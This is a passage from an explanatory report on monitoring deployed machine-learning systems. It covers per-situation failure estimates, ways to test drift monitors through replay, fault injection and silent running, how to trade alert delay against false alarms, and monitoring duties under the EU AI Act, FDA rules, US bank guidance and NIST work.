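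The claim might still be true. Even if the real rate were 1 in 20,000, doctors would have a 78% chance of finding at least one error among 30,000 patients. They should reopen the claim and gather more evidence. To support it again, they would need about 47,000 patients with only that one error. Meanwhile, a doctor could check the scores of all patients with advanced heart failure.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a process for autonomous systems in which engineers attach monitors to claims in the safety case. Some monitors check assumptions about sensors or controls. Others track the engineers' confidence in a claim and reopen the claim if confidence falls below a threshold such as 0.95. After an alert or a software update, engineers classify the affected claims as valid, invalid or uncertain.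 They then decide whether each doubtful claim needs a new mathematical proof, a simulation or a manual review, prioritising by safety and the cost of the evidence.

Their example is a robot that measures radiation in a nuclear store, slows down above one radiation level and stops above a higher one. The researchers have built only the part that operates before release, which updates the written argument when certain verification results change. The monitoring and repair stages are still a proposal, so there is no evidence yet of how well they work in use.

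#### Estimating failures in each situation

An indicator that covers all conditions can miss a failure in one of them. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, August 2026) describes a method of the same name that keeps a separate estimate for each situation, such as rain at night or fog at dawn. Engineers can gather the evidence in shadow mode, in which the model makes predictions but doesn't control anything.

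The method starts with no evidence and counts successes and failures in each situation. With its standard settings, the estimated success rate and the uncertainty are

success rate = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (cases + 2)

The uncertainty is 1 when there are no cases and approaches 0 as cases accumulate. If the system can't identify its situation with certainty, it divides the evidence among the possible situations according to their probabilities. For example, if it estimates a 20% chance of fog and an 80% chance of clear weather, one missed pedestrian adds 0.2 failures to the count for fog and 0.8 to the count for clear weather.

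Herd and colleagues tested the method on a model that finds people in photographs taken from cars. The success rate is recall, the share of people the model detected.

| Conditions | Detected | Missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% | 0.005 |
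| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% | 0.083 |

The overall figure doesn't show how poor the result is in fog. CUBICS can also combine the situations into one estimate, weighting each by how often it occurs. This gives the same 65%, but with about 21 times as much uncertainty as pooling all the cases, because it allows for situations with little evidence and for doubt about how common each one is.

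The photographs taken in fog at dawn or dusk included only 22 people. If they were independent cases, a model with a true recall of 65% would detect five or fewer of them less than once in 10,000 times. But several may have appeared in the same photograph, where one patch of thick fog could hide them all, so the evidence is weaker than that. The researchers suggest restricting use in these conditions or collecting more data. For a car, restricting use first is safer.

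The method avoids drawing firm conclusions from very few cases. The photographs contained only one truck in fog at night, and the model missed it. A simple calculation would give a recall of 0%, while CUBICS gives 33% with an uncertainty of 0.67. That 33% comes mostly from the starting assumption, so engineers should treat it as a sign that they need more tests.

Misidentifying the situation can make the model look safer than it is. When the researchers wrongly assigned clear-weather cases to fog at dawn, even a few such mistakes noticeably raised the estimate for fog, because there was so little real evidence to outweigh them. The number of situations also grows quickly as conditions are added. Ten conditions with three possible values each would produce 59,049 situations, most with few cases or none.

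CUBICS is also slow to reflect drift because it never discounts old evidence. If recall in clear daytime conditions fell from 65% to 50%, the estimate after another 1,000 cases would still be 62%. Engineers need to run a test for rising errors alongside it or give recent cases more weight. They also need to look for conditions missing from their list, because the combined estimate leaves those out.

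## Testing the monitors and meeting legal duties to monitor

A monitor that has raised no alert for a year may be watching a healthy system, or it may not work. The hospital group can find out which by replaying past incidents, injecting known faults, and running new monitors silently before they may alert anyone. Four measures describe the results:

- Detection delay is the time from the start of a harmful change to the alert.
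- The average time between false alarms is how long the monitor typically runs between alerts when nothing is wrong.
- The share of alerts that led to action counts the alerts after which staff repaired, retrained or restricted something.
- Missed incidents are harmful changes that ended, or that someone found in another way, before the monitor raised an alert.

### Replaying past incidents

In a replay, engineers feed the monitor old records in the order they arrived. They hold back each outcome for 30 days, because a monitor that receives outcomes early will seem to detect drift faster than it could in use. They also set the thresholds before the replay starts. Naveed and colleagues recommend checking thresholds on a later period than the one used to choose them.

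If the hospital's log contains three past incidents and the monitor catches all of them, its true detection rate could still be as low as 37%, because a monitor with that rate has a 5% chance (0.37³) of catching all three. The log also contains only incidents that somebody noticed, which may be easier to detect.

### Injecting known faults

Engineers can create as many test incidents as they need by damaging copies of the data. For example, they might copy a day's discharge records, set the field for earlier stays to zero in 15% of them, and send the damaged copy to the monitor while the nurses keep working from the original records. Repeating this with different days and different amounts of damage shows how large a fault has to be before the monitor detects it.

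The same method works for outcomes. In an earlier example, two changes together left the return rate after the calls at 26.4%, just inside the plan's range of 26–32%. If engineers simulated many months with that true rate, the observed rate would fall below 26% by chance in about two months out of five. They would learn before release that this indicator can take months to fall outside its range, even while the calls prevent only half as many readmissions as they should.

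Naveed and colleagues suggest injecting faults into every part of the system, including several at once, and measuring whether the monitoring identifies where the trouble began or only raises alerts about its effects elsewhere. The hospital could test its staff's response too, by sending an unannounced test alert on a Saturday and timing how long the data engineer takes to act on it. This would also show whether alerts are going to someone who has left the hospital, in which case even a perfect detector would be of little use.

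Like counterfactual model testing, fault injection covers only the faults that engineers think of.

### Running a monitor silently

A silent monitor runs on live data and writes its alerts to a log instead of sending them. Staff later check whether each alert was justified. Somebody should still read the log every day, since it would be wrong to leave a real fault unrepaired for the sake of the test.

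Silent running is a good way to estimate false alarms, but it may take longer than teams expect. By the rule used earlier for rare errors, if a monitor raises no false alarms in n days, the upper bound on its false-alarm rate is about 3/n a day. After a month without one, the group can conclude only that false alarms come no more than once every ten days on average. To show that they come less than once in 79 days, it would need about eight months without one. Replaying old, uneventful days can supply some of that evidence, provided the data haven't changed much since.

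### Weighing delay against false alarms

The hospital's daily check on earlier stays shows the trade-off between these measures. Normally 60% of records show no earlier stay, and the plan's alert goes off when the share is 5 percentage points higher. A fault that puts zeros in 15% of records raises the share to 66%. With 333 discharges a day, chance moves the share by about 2.7 points, so a narrow margin causes false alarms, while a wide one delays the real alert.

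To choose a margin, the group needs to know what each mistake costs. Suppose the fault replaces 150 of the 1,000 patients on a month's list, and 20% of the replacements would be readmitted, compared with 36% of the patients they replace. The calls then prevent 4.8 fewer readmissions a month (150 × 0.16 × 0.20), or 0.16 fewer a day. If a readmission costs $15,000, each day of delay costs $2,400. Suppose also that a false alarm costs $1,000 in staff time and that the fault happens twice a year.

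| Margin | Average time between false alarms | Average delay | Yearly cost of false alarms | Yearly cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 32 days | 1.5 days | $11,400 | $7,400 | $18,800 |
| 6 points | 79 days | 2.0 days | $4,600 | $9,600 | $14,200 |
| 7 points | 219 days | 2.9 days | $1,700 | $13,700 | $15,400 |
| 8 points | 1.9 years | 4.5 days | $500 | $21,800 | $22,300 |
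| 10 points | 28 years | 16 days | Under $100 | $77,700 | $77,700 |

A 6-point margin is the cheapest of these. The 10-point margin suggested earlier is enough to catch a dropped field, but it is a poor choice for this partial fault.

The best margin depends on guesses that staff should revisit. If a false alarm cost $5,000, perhaps because nurses abandoned the list for a day, a margin of 7 points would be cheapest. If the fault happened ten times a year, the cheapest margin would be 5 points. The calculation leaves out what a readmission means to the patient and the risk that alert fatigue slows staff's response to the next alert.

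The share of alerts that led to action can mislead when used alone, because a team that aimed for a high share would choose a monitor that rarely raises alerts. With a 6-point margin, the group should expect about 4.6 false alarms and two real ones a year, so only 30% of alerts would lead to a repair. With a 10-point margin, nearly all alerts would lead to a repair, but that is the worst setting in the table.

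Missed incidents are the hardest to count because no alert records them. If the fault lasted three days before an unrelated software update fixed it, the 6-point margin would miss it one time in eight and the 10-point margin about five times in six. Staff would have to find these cases through complaints, audits, or the doctors' review of labels. For the same reason, Naveed and colleagues recommend checking a sample of cases that raised no alert.

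### How much published evidence there is

Few published descriptions of monitors include tests like these. The review by Naveed and colleagues, dated November 2026, covers 94 sources, of which 37 are academic and 57 are "gray" literature such as tool websites and preprints. An approach or tool is the subject of 78 of them:

| Evidence that the monitor works | Sources |
|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 45 |
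| Offline or controlled evaluation | 24 |
| Evaluation in live production | 9 |

Of the 45 without an evaluation, 42 are gray literature. Vendors tend to make claims about scale instead. One vendor reports that it has monitored more than 10 billion predictions, which is evidence that people use the tool but not that it catches faults. Even the evaluations mostly cover technical matters such as accuracy and speed, and rarely how monitoring affects staff or the business.

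Naveed and colleagues counted publications rather than organisations, so their figure of 45 out of 78 doesn't mean that the same share of monitors in industry is untested. A bank that tests its monitors every month has little reason to publish the results, and a product page is unlikely to report a careful experiment. The researchers excluded methods with no link to practitioners or real deployments, even those tested thoroughly on benchmarks, so the figures don't describe drift-detection research as a whole. They also excluded gray sources whose terms restrict research use or comparisons with competitors. The review does show that a team choosing a monitor will usually find no public evidence that it works in live use.

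Only two sources monitor concept drift specifically, but many more track predictive performance against known outcomes. Tracking performance can reveal concept drift without identifying it as such, including changes like the effect of the heart-failure clinic, which no check on the inputs would reveal.

No source covers all five layers of a system, and only eight cover four. Four would be complete coverage for the hospital's model, because it has no layer for planning and tool use by AI agents. The finding is more worrying for agents, which have all five layers. The most common problem, raised in 31 of the 94 sources, is the difficulty of tracing a fault to the right component.

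The 16 sources in the review that study practitioners give better evidence about actual practice. They draw on surveys of 720 people and interviews with 126. They can show which problems people report, such as unclear ownership and poorly chosen thresholds, but not how often monitors fail.

*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), a second review, reached a similar view of the evidence after examining 44 studies of how teams put principles such as fairness and accountability into practice. Many of the studies propose designs or prototypes, but fewer test them in realistic or long-running use. The choice of studies was partly a matter of judgement, as two researchers who separately decided which full papers to include had an agreement score of 0.28, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. They settled their differences by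 discussion.

### The EU AI Act

Some organisations will have to monitor their AI systems by law, whether or not they are convinced that monitoring works. *Article 72* of the European Union's AI Act, available on the European Commission's website, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to set up post-market monitoring in proportion to the risks. Providers are the companies or public bodies that develop these systems or put them into service under their own name. They must collect, document and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use the data to evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Where relevant, they must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems.

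The provider must also write a monitoring plan and include it in the system's technical documentation. A July 2026 amendment gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template. Providers that already have a monitoring plan under certain other EU product laws can add the new elements to it, if the result protects people equally well.

The same package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements that providers have to monitor against. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and essential services. For AI inside regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same date for the expected completion of the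 roll-out. The original deadline for stand-alone systems was 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, but not Article 72, which is in Chapter IX. The omission makes little practical difference, because Sections 1 and 2 define which systems are high-risk and what they must comply with. Until those sections apply, a provider has no requirements to evaluate its system against.

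Article 72 requires evidence about more than the model, but it doesn't clearly require evidence about the goal. The Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, which the provider writes down. If the hospital's supplier wrote "to estimate the risk of readmission within 30 days", accurate predictions would be enough to show good performance. If it wrote "to reduce avoidable readmissions", the supplier would also need to know whether the calls reduced them. The requirements for high-risk systems include managing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so in either case the supplier would have to look for harm, but not necessarily for benefit.

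The supplier also lacks much of the evidence about the goal. For example, only the hospital knows whether its nurses get through to patients. Article 72 mentions data from the organisations that use a system only as one possible source, so a hospital that wants its supplier to monitor the goal should write data sharing into the contract.

### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must normally review a significant change to software that counts as a medical device, which would make monthly retraining impractical. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission for each one.

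FDA guidance finalized in December 2024 recommends that the plan include a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the hospital's model were a medical device, the plan might allow retraining on data from newer patients as long as the new version reached a stated accuracy on a fixed test.

This is mainly evidence about the device. The maker sets tests to check that the changes keep it safe and effective for its intended use. Such a plan suits data drift better than specification drift. Retraining the model after the heart-failure clinic opened would fit easily, but switching the label from all returns to preventable ones might alter the intended use and so require a new submission, which could give a maker a reason to keep an outdated label.

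In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use, including how to detect and respond to drift. The request covers evidence closer to the system's goal, such as clinical outcomes, but it imposes no legal duties.

### Models in US banks

US bank regulators replaced their 15-year-old guidance on models in April 2026. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued with two other agencies, recommends that development begin with a clear statement of the model's purpose. After release, the guidance says, a bank should check whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients or markets change. It also recommends outcomes analysis, which compares the model's outputs with what happened to judge the model against its objectives and business use.

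Because the guidance refers to business use, it covers more than accuracy. Suppose a bank built a model to predict which borrowers would default and later began using it to set credit limits. The predictions might stay as accurate as ever while the new limits led to larger losses. The guidance directly warns that even a sound and accurate model can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it. But the guidance is concerned with the bank's own goal. The agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, so a model that wrongly refused creditworthy people would matter here mainly because it costs the bank money.

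The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators call novel and rapidly evolving. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the three agencies, said in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies planned to ask for information about how banks use such systems. In the meantime, the guidance leaves each bank to work out suitable controls for them.

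### NIST's work on deployed AI

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that develops measurement methods and voluntary standards, has started from the practical difficulties. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, draw on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They sort monitoring into six categories:

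| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure |
| Human factors | Whether the system is transparent to people and of high quality |
| Security | Resistance to attack and misuse |
| Compliance | Adherence to regulations and directives |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether the system promotes human flourishing |

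The last category comes closest to the hospital's goal, and a team that worked through the list would at least have to consider effects on people. But the report requires no evidence about the model or the goal. It records problems and open questions, such as how often to monitor and how much to rely on automatic checks, and it describes validated methods as still "nascent". Rao and colleagues also report that practitioners repeatedly called for more guidance on field studies and on monitoring incidents, two of the methods most likely to show how a system affects the people it is meant to help.
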